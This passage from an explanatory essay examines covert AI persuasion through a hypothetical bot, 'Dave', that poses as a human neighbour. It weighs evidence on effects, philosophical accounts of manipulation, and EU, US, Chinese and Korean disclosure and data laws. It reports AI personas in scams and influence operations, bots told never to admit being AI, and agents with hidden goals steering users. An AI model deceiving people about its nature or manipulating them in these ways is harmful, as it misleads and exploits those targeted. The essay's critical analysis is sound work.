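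### Why nobody knows the effect

Each kind of operator uses some elements of the concern, but none of the cases comes with good evidence about all of them.

| Case | Individual profile | Tailoring | Hidden machine | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam compounds | Yes, mostly from questions | Yes | Humans send text that AI helped write | Large losses, but AI's share is unknown |
| Fake Indonesian dating agency | Estimate of what each victim could pay | Advertisements chosen by interest | Yes, with human help later | Scammers' own unverified figures |
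| Chinese dating apps | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, with humans for video calls | Message counts |
| GoLaxy | Yes, according to its files | Claimed | Claimed | None known |
| Influence operations in OpenAI's 2026 reports | Rarely | Mostly by country or group | AI-written posts, little conversation | Views, followers and press pickup |
| Massive Blue | Unclear | Personas suited to a setting | Yes | No known arrests by summer 2024 |

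To measure the effect of such a system, researchers need to know who interacted with it and what similar people did without it. A company like OpenAI sees how operators use its models, and a social media platform sees views and replies, but neither sees how people then vote or whether they send money. Operators could run controlled tests on their own targets, but they have no reason to publish the results and a strong incentive to exaggerate their success to their bosses.

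A real effect could also be too small to show up in polls, yet large enough to decide a very close race. Suppose a covert AI talks with 25,000 voters, as many people as the dating apps reached, in a state where five million vote. If it changes one in 20 of their votes, the effect Chen and colleagues assumed for a political chatbot, it changes 1,250 votes, or 0.025% of the total. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Reducing that margin to 0.025 points would require a sample of some 15 million, three times the number of voters.

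The known cases are also a skewed sample. AI companies report only the operators they catch, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. That choice probably makes misuse look more sophisticated than it usually is. But operators who run downloaded models on private machines never appear in either company's records, and the most careful operators are the most likely to stay hidden.

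A video with four views can't have changed many minds, however persuasive it was. The lack of proven mass effects is therefore good evidence that many political operations have struggled to find an audience, but we can't infer much from it about whether covert conversation influences the people it reaches.

The dating-app studio may hold the most useful data. About a quarter of the accounts in its matching pool were not AI-driven, so its payment records could show whether users spent more on machines than on people, provided the apps matched users with both in much the same way. The records couldn't show how many users would have kept paying if they had known they were talking to machines.

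## What is wrong with concealment if it does not always persuade more?

Many people would object to Dave even if concealment often adds little to an AI's effect on political opinions. Whether they are right depends partly on what manipulation is, which philosophers still dispute, and partly on what harm concealment does to people apart from any change in their opinions.

A simpler version of the bus tax case makes it easier to compare explanations of what is wrong with concealment. Suppose Dave's operator drops the story about the sick father and sends residents one true argument, that the tax will cost an average household $200 a year. Half of them get it from "Dave" and half from an account labeled as AI, and support for the tax falls by five points in both groups. The operator can also hide or disclose its own interest in defeating the tax and that it chose this argument after reading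 people's old posts.

### Hidden influence and faulty thinking

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. People who know about an influence can weigh it and resist it, so the decision remains theirs. In one of the paper's examples, someone who loves martinis plans an evening of drinking against their own better judgement. Friends post articles about alcohol and weight gain where this person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, although the articles were true and the decision was a better one.

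By this standard, neither a true argument nor an AI label excuses a hidden aim. Residents can see that the message opposes the tax, but not who is behind it or why. Susser and colleagues offer a comparison with health warnings on cigarette packets, whose purpose everyone understands. If the public learned that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would drink instead, they would rightly feel manipulated.

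The hidden machine is a harder case, because residents know that Dave is trying to change their minds. But the definition also covers influence that people fail to notice because it undermines "usually reliable assumptions", and on a local forum one such assumption is that a neighbour is a person. The equal effect of the two messages does not settle the matter, because Susser and colleagues care about how people reach a decision, whatever they decide. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better. But they also hold that manipulation has to affect the person's decision-making. If a resident ignored Dave's name and thought only about the $200, the operator used a manipulative practice on her without manipulating her.

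Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, focuses on how influence affects a person's thinking and feeling. On this account, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of three ideals: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should suit the situation. The message passes this test when it carries the AI label, but not when it is signed "Dave", because the name creates a false belief about the author, though not about the tax.

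On Noggle's account, an AI that discloses everything can still manipulate people, for example by frightening them more than the danger warrants. Susser and colleagues disagree, arguing that people who give in to an open guilt trip have either acted on bad reasons or had no acceptable alternative. Noggle objects in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) that guilt trips and nagging are ordinary examples of manipulation and are hard to miss. Noggle's argument is stronger, so even complete disclosure would not make every message acceptable.

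### When nobody planned the trick

Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires someone to have hidden the influence on purpose. But an operator might just tell an LLM to defeat the tax and let it choose the method. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful decisions without being told which tactics to use. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that definitions based on trickery work for AI that people use as a tool, but are hard to apply when the system itself does the tricking, because AI systems are generally thought to lack intentions.

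Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, therefore look for features that do not depend on a human schemer:

- **Incentive:** changing people's beliefs or behaviour earns the system a better score in training.
- **Intent:** the system's behaviour looks like planning, and not like an accident.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
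- **Harm:** on one proposal, people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

In the bus tax example, the same system sends the same argument with the same effect, so the two messages differ only in covertness. A definition that requires harm would therefore count the message from Dave as manipulation only if turning against the tax was bad for the residents. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, but they leave open what people must be unaware of, which could be how the system was trained, how it makes decisions, or that it is there.

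According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness rather than intent: manipulators do not care whether their influence shows people good reasons. By this definition, Dave's operator would be manipulating both groups if he let an LLM judge pick the winning draft, as the Zurich researchers did, and did not care why the $200 argument won.

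Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to each other. Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions (roughly, with the relevant information and time to think), and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. The false name therefore deceives people about the author. But whether the argument manipulates a resident depends on how she would vote if well informed, which is the same under both labels. Even a true argument can manipulate her by leaving things out, such as how much the new buses would save her.

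| What makes influence manipulative or deceptive | Human name on an AI's message | Hidden aim | Hidden profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hidden | Wrong where people can normally assume that a person is writing | Wrong under either label | Wrong, and worse with closer targeting |
| It causes faulty thinking or feeling | Wrong, because it creates a false belief | Wrong if the operator poses as neutral | Wrong if it misdirects attention or fear |
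| Some mix of incentive, intent, covertness and harm | More covert, but perhaps not enough | More covert | More covert |
| It leads away from informed judgement | Deceptive about the author | Wrong if it leads to a choice the person would reject when informed | The same test applies |

Susser and colleagues give extra weight to targeting because they expect it to make hidden influence more effective. The experiments on tailoring weaken that reason, since using a profile usually added little persuasive effect.

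### Consent, experience and accountability

Concealing that a speaker is an AI takes away people's choice about whether to listen to one, even if those who stay on the line would be no harder to persuade. Carroll and colleagues point out that people cannot consent to an influence they do not know about. The sharp fall in purchases in the sales-call experiment suggests that many people would act on the information if they had it.

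Some philosophers doubt that the wrong has much to do with autonomy, the ability to make one's own choices. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own decisions, and that people might reasonably accept some of it, as they do in courtship. But people in a courtship know roughly what to expect, while members of a forum that bans AI-generated comments have already refused to converse with AI there.

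*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes deception as harmful in itself because it "always" circumvents a person's rational decision-making. This claim is stronger than the consent argument requires. A resident who checks the $200 figure and finds it correct has reasoned well, whoever sent it, but she has still lost the choice of whom to argue with.

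False claims of experience are a separate wrong. Dave's story about losing home help would be evidence of what such taxes do to families if a real neighbour had told it, but it is not evidence of anything, because it never happened. The Blog of the APA's *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025) distinguishes misleading content from false beliefs about what an AI system is. An AI label on Dave's account would correct the belief that he is human and make the story about his father absurd, but it would not correct an invented statistic.

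A neighbour who lies about a tax has to face the people he misled, whereas Dave's operator can delete the account and open another. Carroll and colleagues say that designers remain responsible for their systems even when the systems act unpredictably, but residents cannot complain to someone they cannot identify. This is mainly an argument for naming the operator, since an account labelled as AI can be as anonymous as Dave, and so can a human using a pseudonym.

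### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more worried about the harm to everyone else. His May 2023 essay in The Atlantic, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, called AI systems that pass for humans "counterfeit people" and proposed outlawing both making them and passing them on. Like counterfeit money, they harm more than the people who accept them. Dennett expected enormous damage to human trust even if people learned to expose the fakes. He also called the practice "social vandalism" in a conversation with the BBC's Tom Chatfield, quoted in jmason.ie's *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2026). Chatfield explains that it endangers people's efforts to judge others' claims and experiences together.

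Concealment harms honest people because readers cannot tell them from machines. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20% chance that the last tax rise forced families to cut back on home help. If it did, 4% of the posts about the tax will report such a case. If it did not, 1% still will, through error or exaggeration. Reading one of these posts multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, so the resident now thinks the chance is 50%. Then machines start posting the same story whether or not it is true, and the shares rise to 6% and 3%. If the resident knows this, the same post only doubles the odds, to 1:2, which is a chance of 33%. A neighbour's true story then raises the resident's estimate by about 13 percentage points instead of 30. A resident who does not know about the machines still raises the estimate to 50%, which is now too high.

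There is some evidence that people already suspect real humans of being AI. In the experiment with unidentified advisers, about half of those who had talked to a human thought their adviser was an AI. But that was a laboratory task, and nobody has shown how much covert AI has reduced trust on an ordinary forum.

Dennett's larger claims have less support. In his essay, he called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and warned that they could reproduce and talk people into accepting their own subjugation. Most of the political operations that AI companies have exposed struggled to find an audience, and eight weeks of covert persuasion about basic income barely changed opinions. The argument about trust applies even if the machines are less powerful than Dennett feared, provided there are enough of them. Three years after the essay, the cognitive scientist Gary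 Marcus renewed Dennett's call for a ban in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*.

Some readers of Daily Nous thought that Dennett's own philosophy undermined the argument. Dennett had long held that a system has beliefs and goals to the extent that treating it as if it had them helps predict its behavior. These readers asked what makes a chatbot counterfeit if this works for it. Others replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. That reply is convincing, because Dave could have real beliefs about buses and still be lying about having a father.

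### Ghostwriters, stigma and useful lies

People already tolerate speakers who use someone else's words. Politicians read speeches their staff wrote, and call-centre workers follow scripts. The test of reliable assumptions explains most of this tolerance. Listeners know that politicians have speechwriters, and the politician answers for the speech. Callers know that the worker represents the company. Readers of Dave's posts have no such knowledge, and nobody answers for what the posts say.

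AI that writes under a real person's name falls in between. If the person reads and approves each message, it is much like ghostwriting. But Matt Robb did not know what his agent was writing, so nobody vouched for what it told the buyer.

The test also implies that covert AI could become more acceptable by spreading. If it became so common that people stopped assuming a neighbour was human, Dave would no longer be undermining a reliable assumption. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by writing that people "ought to be able to assume" that nobody is secretly staging their lives. But this claim about what people are owed needs support from something like Dennett's argument about trust.

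Another objection is that labels stigmatise useful help. People feel less heard when they believe an AI wrote a message, so an honest label can take away some of its comfort. A person who writes poorly in a second language may reasonably fear that readers will dismiss a post labelled as AI-assisted. This is a good reason not to give the same label to an AI-edited post and an account that no human controls. It is a weaker reason to deceive someone seeking comfort, who may care whether anyone is actually sorry for her. If she does, her disappointment on learning the truth is not a mistake that others should correct by lying.

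Concealment is hardest to oppose when the lie helps the person who believes it. In Ballot and colleagues' study, for example, a false human label seemed to weaken COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs more than an honest label did. Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view is that manipulation always counts against an action, but that a large enough benefit can outweigh it if no less objectionable method would work.

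A health service would struggle to meet that condition, because the AI also weakened these beliefs when it was honestly labelled, so the extra effect of the lie would have to justify it. Many of the people the lie was meant to help already suspect the authorities of deceiving them, and discovering it would prove them right. It would also be hard to limit permission to deceive to people with good causes, since people campaigning against vaccines may be equally sure that they are correcting a dangerous error.

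### Judging influence against public deliberation

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging an AI's influence by comparing it with a deliberative poll, a process that people already consider fair. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens state their opinions, read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then state their opinions again. Under this standard, an AI should change people's views much as the poll would have. People can accept the standard without agreeing on which opinions are right. It is also a practical approximation of Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, since participants get more information and more time to think than voters usually have.

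The researchers took 65 policy proposals on taxes, energy, voting rules, chatbot behavior and other subjects from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the LLM for an average of ten minutes, and a control group talked to it about travel. The researchers instructed the LLMs to act as discussion partners, not to persuade.

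Opinions on the 65 proposals tended to move in the same direction after these conversations as they had in the polls. The association was statistically significant for the political proposals (P = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (P = 0.01). The control group showed no significant association, but it was only a third as large, so an association would have been harder to detect. The six LLMs had similar effects on opinions, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable and less convincing than most of the others.

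The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the deliberative polls, but it did not shrink after the conversations with LLMs. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that users may hear more of what they want to hear from an LLM than from a fellow citizen with opposing views, though they did not test this.

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that an LLM could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They therefore treat a poor match with the polls as a warning sign, but do not want developers to train models to match the polls perfectly. The method also needs a recent poll on the same question. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A small town is unlikely ever to hold a poll about its bus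 tax.

The participants knew they were talking to an AI, so the study tested ordinary assistants, not covert ones. The benchmark could be applied to a covert AI, but it measures only how opinions change, so the $200 argument would get the same score whether it came from Dave or the account labeled as AI.

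## What does the law forbid, and what must be disclosed?

The European Union, the United States, China and South Korea all regulate parts of what Dave does. Separate laws cover manipulation, chatbots, personal data and political advertising, and they put duties on different people.

To compare them, suppose residents will vote on the bus tax in a referendum. A group that opposes the tax has hired a small consultancy, which built Dave by connecting a commercial LLM to software that reads people's old posts and publishes replies. The woman has never heard of the group or the consultancy.

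### Europe's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if two conditions hold. The technique must distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

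Dave's story about his father is plainly deceptive. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe deceptive techniques as false or misleading information that is meant to deceive people, or does deceive them, and influences their behaviour. The guidelines also give the example of systems that tailor highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data, a form of manipulation that the ban covers if it leads to significant harm.

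Distortion is harder to establish. The Commission says the effect must be substantial and go beyond "lawful persuasion". Authorities need to show only that the technique was likely to change people's behaviour, not that it did. They normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but for highly personalised messages they may consider the effect on a particular person.

The consultancy could also cite the experiments in which labelling the source as human made little or no difference, and argue that hiding the machine changed nobody's vote. The story about an invented father is harder to defend, although the experiments have not separately measured how much such stories add to persuasion.

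The case would probably fail the harm requirement. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a vote against a bus tax fits none of them well. Broader harm to society can make a case more serious, but the effects on individuals must still be "material and significant in each case". A covert AI that decided a close election might escape the ban because it did no single voter enough harm. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

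An automated romance scam fits the ban much better, because the deception costs the victim their savings. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative to defraud someone. Fraud was already a crime, but the AI Act also covers whoever puts such a system on the market, so authorities can act before anyone loses money.

The ban does not require intent, so the consultancy could not excuse itself by saying that it had only told the LLM to win and that the LLM had come up with the father. The Commission makes an exception for incidental behaviour, such as a chatbot getting a fact wrong, if the provider has taken suitable precautions. An AI label is not a complete defence, because a labelled chatbot can still meet all the ban's conditions.

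Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the general ban on manipulation, it requires significant harm, but authorities do not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission counts poverty and, in some cases, temporary unemployment or heavy debt as such situations, but not loneliness or grievances, because anyone can experience them. An AI that searches people's posts for signs of loneliness is therefore outside this ban, though the ban on manipulation may cover it. The woman's worries about money and her mother would probably not qualify either.

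The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold for both bans is high and partly subjective. The digital omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, has since added prohibited practices to Article 5, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### Europe's duty to disclose the machine

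Article 50(1) of the AI Act is much easier to apply to Dave. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the amended text, which does not mention harm, intent or persuasion.

A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use as a provider, so the consultancy would have to disclose. It could object that it never put its name on Dave, but a court would have little reason to let an operator avoid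 a disclosure rule by also hiding its own name.

The company that made the underlying LLM is probably not liable under Article 50(1), which covers finished systems, not general-purpose models. The Commission only encourages model developers to build in disclosure. If the consultancy had bought a ready-made bot, the seller would be the provider and would have to make sure people learned they were talking to an AI, whoever used the bot. That would be hard if the seller let customers turn the disclosure off.

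The Commission explicitly includes bots on social networks, even when the bot starts the conversation. The bot must disclose that it is an AI by the first interaction with each person, so Dave's first reply to the woman would have to make this clear. The consultancy could not rely on its terms and conditions, an invisible watermark or the label "assistant" to tell people. One prominent notice is usually enough, but companion chatbots, systems that deal with children and some other risky uses are likely to need reminders.

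Providers must also design their systems to disclose that they are AI when someone asks or seems likely to be confused. An operator who builds a bot with the instruction "Never say you are AI", as *RealityTest* did, would therefore break the rule as the Commission reads it.

The law does not require disclosure where it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt, such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers. It also rejects the argument that everybody now knows chatbots exist, because that knowledge does not help people recognise one. A bot that poses as a neighbour on a public forum could not use the exception.

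The guidelines go further for AI agents, requiring them to disclose both that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If the sale had taken place in the EU, Meta's Muse would have had to tell Usman that it was an AI answering on Matt Robb's behalf. Dave would have to name whoever he was working for, which would reveal at least part of his hidden purpose. But Article 50(1) itself only requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may decide that the Commission has read too much into the text.

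A different part of Article 50 covers AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It puts the duty on deployers, so it could apply to a consultancy that had bought its bot. It is debatable whether a forum reply that tries to persuade one resident counts as such a text. The rule exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility, but the Commission expects whoever takes that responsibility to be publicly identifiable. The consultancy therefore could not qualify for the exemption by having an employee approve Dave's posts while it remained anonymous.

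### Who is exempt?

The duty in Article 50(1) covers direct interaction with an AI, so it does not apply when a person properly reviews and sends each message as the main participant in the conversation. This article would therefore not require most scam compound workers who paste in replies from ChatGPT to disclose it, though they would still be committing fraud. The Commission warns companies not to abuse this exception. The duty still applies to a bot's messages if a human merely could step in.

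Police have their own exemption if the law authorises them to use the system to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, with safeguards for other people's rights. The Commission's example is an "AI-undercover agent". An AI persona that contacts suspected traffickers, like those Massive Blue sells in the United States, could qualify. One that befriends protesters who are not suspected of any crime would be much harder to justify.

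Researchers may also be exempt. The AI Act does not cover systems developed and put into service only for scientific research, and the Commission applies this exemption to an experiment on whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. The University of Zurich's researchers posted on Reddit before Article 50 applied. If a team repeated their experiment in the EU today with a system built only for research, it would have a good case that the Act did not require it to disclose the AI. Research ethics rules and data protection law would still apply.

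A private resident who used someone else's bot to argue about buses would have no duty as a deployer, because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use. This exemption covers only deployers, so the bot's provider would still have to disclose that the bot is an AI.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the digital omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before Article 50 took effect. For systems already on the market, the omnibus postponed the duty to mark AI output in a machine-readable form until 2 December 2026. It gave Dave's operator no extra time, because chatbots, including older ones, had to start disclosing that they were AI on 2 August.

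### The profile and the sponsor

The AI Act's disclosure rule does not require Dave to mention that he has read the woman's posts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, regulates the profile much more closely. The consultancy is the "controller", the party responsible under the GDPR, because it decides why and how to use her data. It needs a legal basis for using her posts even though they are public.

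Under Article 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that gets personal data from a source other than the person must tell them who it is, why it is using the data and where the data came from. If it uses the data to communicate with the person, it must tell them this no later than its first message. Dave's first reply should therefore have come with a notice that named the consultancy, its purpose and the forum. An organisation can sometimes avoid this duty by showing that informing people would take disproportionate effort, but that argument is weak when it is already writing to the person.

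Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for sensitive data. It forbids organisations from processing data that reveal political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless the person has given explicit consent or another listed exception applies. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that this includes data that reveal sexual orientation only indirectly. In its 2023 *Meta Platforms* judgment, the court added that the rule applies whether or not the information is correct, so a consultancy's guesses about people's politics would not be exempt for being wrong.

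Article 9 has an exception for information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The exception probably covers the woman's statement that she will vote for the tax. It is much less likely to cover her lukewarm support for the centre-left, which she never announced and the LLM inferred from years of other posts.

The GDPR also requires organisations to use data fairly. Future of Privacy Forum says this rules out uses that people would not expect or that mislead them. It also notes that political targeting could have a "significant effect" on people under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions without causing the "significant harm" that the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires. Data protection law is therefore more promising for Dave than the ban.

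Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, is stricter still and has applied in full since October 2025. Political advertisements must be labelled as such and name their sponsor. A campaign that uses personal data to target them must explain the main criteria and logic of the targeting, including any use of AI. Online campaigns may target people only with data collected from those people, with their explicit consent, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions. The European Commission expects these rules to keep targeted political advertising within lawful persuasion.

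*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* states that this regulation does not govern AI chatbots. The regulation has no rules written for them, but it defines political advertising as spreading a message "by any means", normally for payment or as part of a campaign, to influence a vote. Under that definition, there is a good case that Dave is an advertisement if a client pays the consultancy to run it. The consultancy would then have to reveal its client and its targeting, and could not use a profile built from old forum posts. The case would be weaker if an unpaid volunteer ran Dave alone.

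European consumer law would restrict Dave more if he were selling something. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, even if they cause no significant harm. It also bans some practices outright, including a trader's false claim to be a consumer. If Dave worked for a home-help company and recommended it while posing as a satisfied customer, the company would break the law even if nobody believed him.

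### California's bot law

The best-known American rule on covert bots is much narrower than Article 50. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot online to intentionally mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only if the user does so to knowingly deceive the person "about the content of the communication" and to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. Ungovr, a tracker of AI laws, dates the rule to July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT.

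The law puts the duty on the person who uses the bot, so in California the consultancy would be liable whether it had built Dave or bought it. The bus tax is on the ballot, so the consultancy is using Dave to influence a vote. If the town council were going to decide the tax and the consultancy used Dave only to get residents to complain to the council, the law would not apply.

The requirement that the deception be about the content could be a larger gap. When Dave invents a father who lost his home help, he deceives the woman about both himself and the facts. But if he makes only the true argument about the $200 cost, the consultancy could argue that nothing in the content is false. The wording also leaves room for a court to answer that an opinion from a neighbour is part of the content.

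Most of the comments in the Zurich experiment, including the false story of a sexual assault, would fall outside this law because they were written to win an argument rather than a sale or a vote. The dating apps that sold coins for messages would be closer to what the law prohibits. According to a California State Assembly summary, the law's definition of a "person" includes governments, but a police bot that gathers intelligence is not selling anything or seeking votes.

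Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot avoids liability, even without naming a sponsor or mentioning a profile. Proving intent would also be difficult without the operator's instructions to the LLM, which only the operator and perhaps the AI company would have.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), titled "Bots: disclosure", would have amended the rule, but a committee held the bill on 29 August 2025. The state's AI Transparency Act, which Ungovr lists as effective from August 2026, requires large AI providers to help people identify generated images, video and audio. It does not cover text, so it would not help the woman recognise Dave.

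### Other American rules

Several states have passed disclosure laws for particular kinds of chatbot. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to tell users that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It also allows people harmed by a violation to sue. Under these laws, a companion app would have to correct a character's false claim to be human, like those made by some characters in *The Ticker Tape*.

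A 2025 Maine law prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in trade in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they disclose that it is not. Since 2024, Utah has required many businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a customer asks. These laws would affect sales and companion chatbots more than a bot that argues about local taxes.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices in commerce, as it did in 2019 over Cambridge Analytica's data collection. It could also act against a shopping bot that claims to be a customer, but it has much less authority over political arguments that do not sell anything.

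The US Constitution also protects anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The decision would make it hard to force every opponent of a bus tax to sign their posts. A rule that only requires bots to identify themselves as bots is easier to defend, because it does not reveal who is behind them. But that also means the woman would not learn who was running the bot, which is much of what she would want to know.

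In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so these laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

### China and South Korea

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. AI services must add visible labels and hidden metadata to what they generate, online platforms must check for signs of AI content and mark suspected cases, and users who post AI content must declare it. In Dave's case, the consultancy would have to declare his replies as AI-generated when it posted them, and the forum would have to check for signs of AI content. The EU, by contrast, does not treat a platform as a deployer merely because it hosts AI text.

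China's 2023 rules on synthetic content required conspicuous labels on services that imitate a person in conversation. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI companions, which proposed clear notices that the user is talking to an AI and reminders after two hours of continuous use. Practice can fall far short of such rules, as it did at the studio whose AI personas chatted with 25,000 dating-app users. The rules apply to services for the public in China, so they offer little protection to foreigners targeted by a company like GoLaxy.

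South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Businesses that offer products or services based on generative AI must tell users so in advance and label the output. The maximum fine for failing to notify users is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The Korean law defines users as people who receive an AI product or service. The woman on the forum did not sign up for anything, so the consultancy could argue that she is not Dave's user and is owed no notice. The EU's rule avoids this problem because it protects anyone who interacts with the system, including strangers the chatbot approaches.

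### What Dave would have to reveal

The table shows what each law requires about the three things the woman does not know. "No rule" means only that the named law has none. Other laws may still apply, such as the general data protection laws in China and South Korea.

| Law | Who has the duty | Hidden machine | Hidden aim or sponsor | Hidden profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Provider and deployer | Illegal only with distortion and significant harm | Same test | Same test |
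| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider | Must disclose unless obvious | Agents must say whom they act for, according to the Commission | No rule |
| GDPR | Whoever decides how to use the data | No rule | Must give identity and purpose | Must disclose; sensitive traits usually need explicit consent |
| EU political advertising regulation, if it covers Dave | Sponsor and the firms it pays | Must disclose AI used in targeting | Must name the sponsor | Must explain targeting; no profile from old posts |
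| California bot law | Whoever uses the bot | Must disclose if deceiving people to win a sale or vote | No rule | No rule |
| China's labelling rules | AI service, platform and person posting | Must label | No rule | No rule |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Business offering the AI | Must tell users | No rule | No rule |

The newer laws focus on AI systems that people may mistake for humans, but in most experiments an AI label by itself has done little to reduce a chatbot's influence. Europe's data protection and political advertising rules do more to address who sponsors a message and how personal profiles are used to target it, but lawmakers did not write them with conversations in mind.

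### Who could find out?

In the EU, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation of the AI Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also checks product safety. Complainants don't have to be victims, so a forum moderator or the campaign for the bus tax could report Dave. The authorities can also investigate without a complaint. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*, they are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 50. The EU's AI Office takes over when the same company provides both the model and the system, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine.

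An authority can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, JURIST reports. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. If the consultancy has a turnover of €1 million, it therefore risks at most

0.03 × €1,000,000 = €30,000.

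A client who badly wants to defeat the tax might regard that as a cost of the campaign. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. It has no such reduction for small companies, although regulators must keep fines proportionate.

By 27 August 2026, less than four weeks after Article 50(1) took effect, no authority had announced a fine under Article 50. It is too early to say whether the rule works. The first cases are likely to involve chatbots that openly belong to a company, because an inspector can visit the company's website and check for a label. The AI Act also applies to operators outside the EU if their output is meant for people in the EU, but an EU regulator would have trouble collecting a fine from an anonymous operator in Cambodia.

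Several parties hold separate pieces of the evidence needed to find Dave. The LLM company may have the consultancy's instructions, the forum has the account's login records and posting times, and the woman has the conversation. The GDPR lets people ask any organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, so she has the right to see her profile, but she would need to know that the consultancy exists to request it.

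## Which disclosures weaken the influence?

A law requiring the consultancy to disclose everything about Dave would protect the woman on the forum only if she noticed the disclosure and it changed how she took his arguments. In experiments, telling people what a chatbot is trying to make them believe has weakened its influence much more than telling them it is an AI, though it has not always worked.

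### An AI label and a statement of purpose

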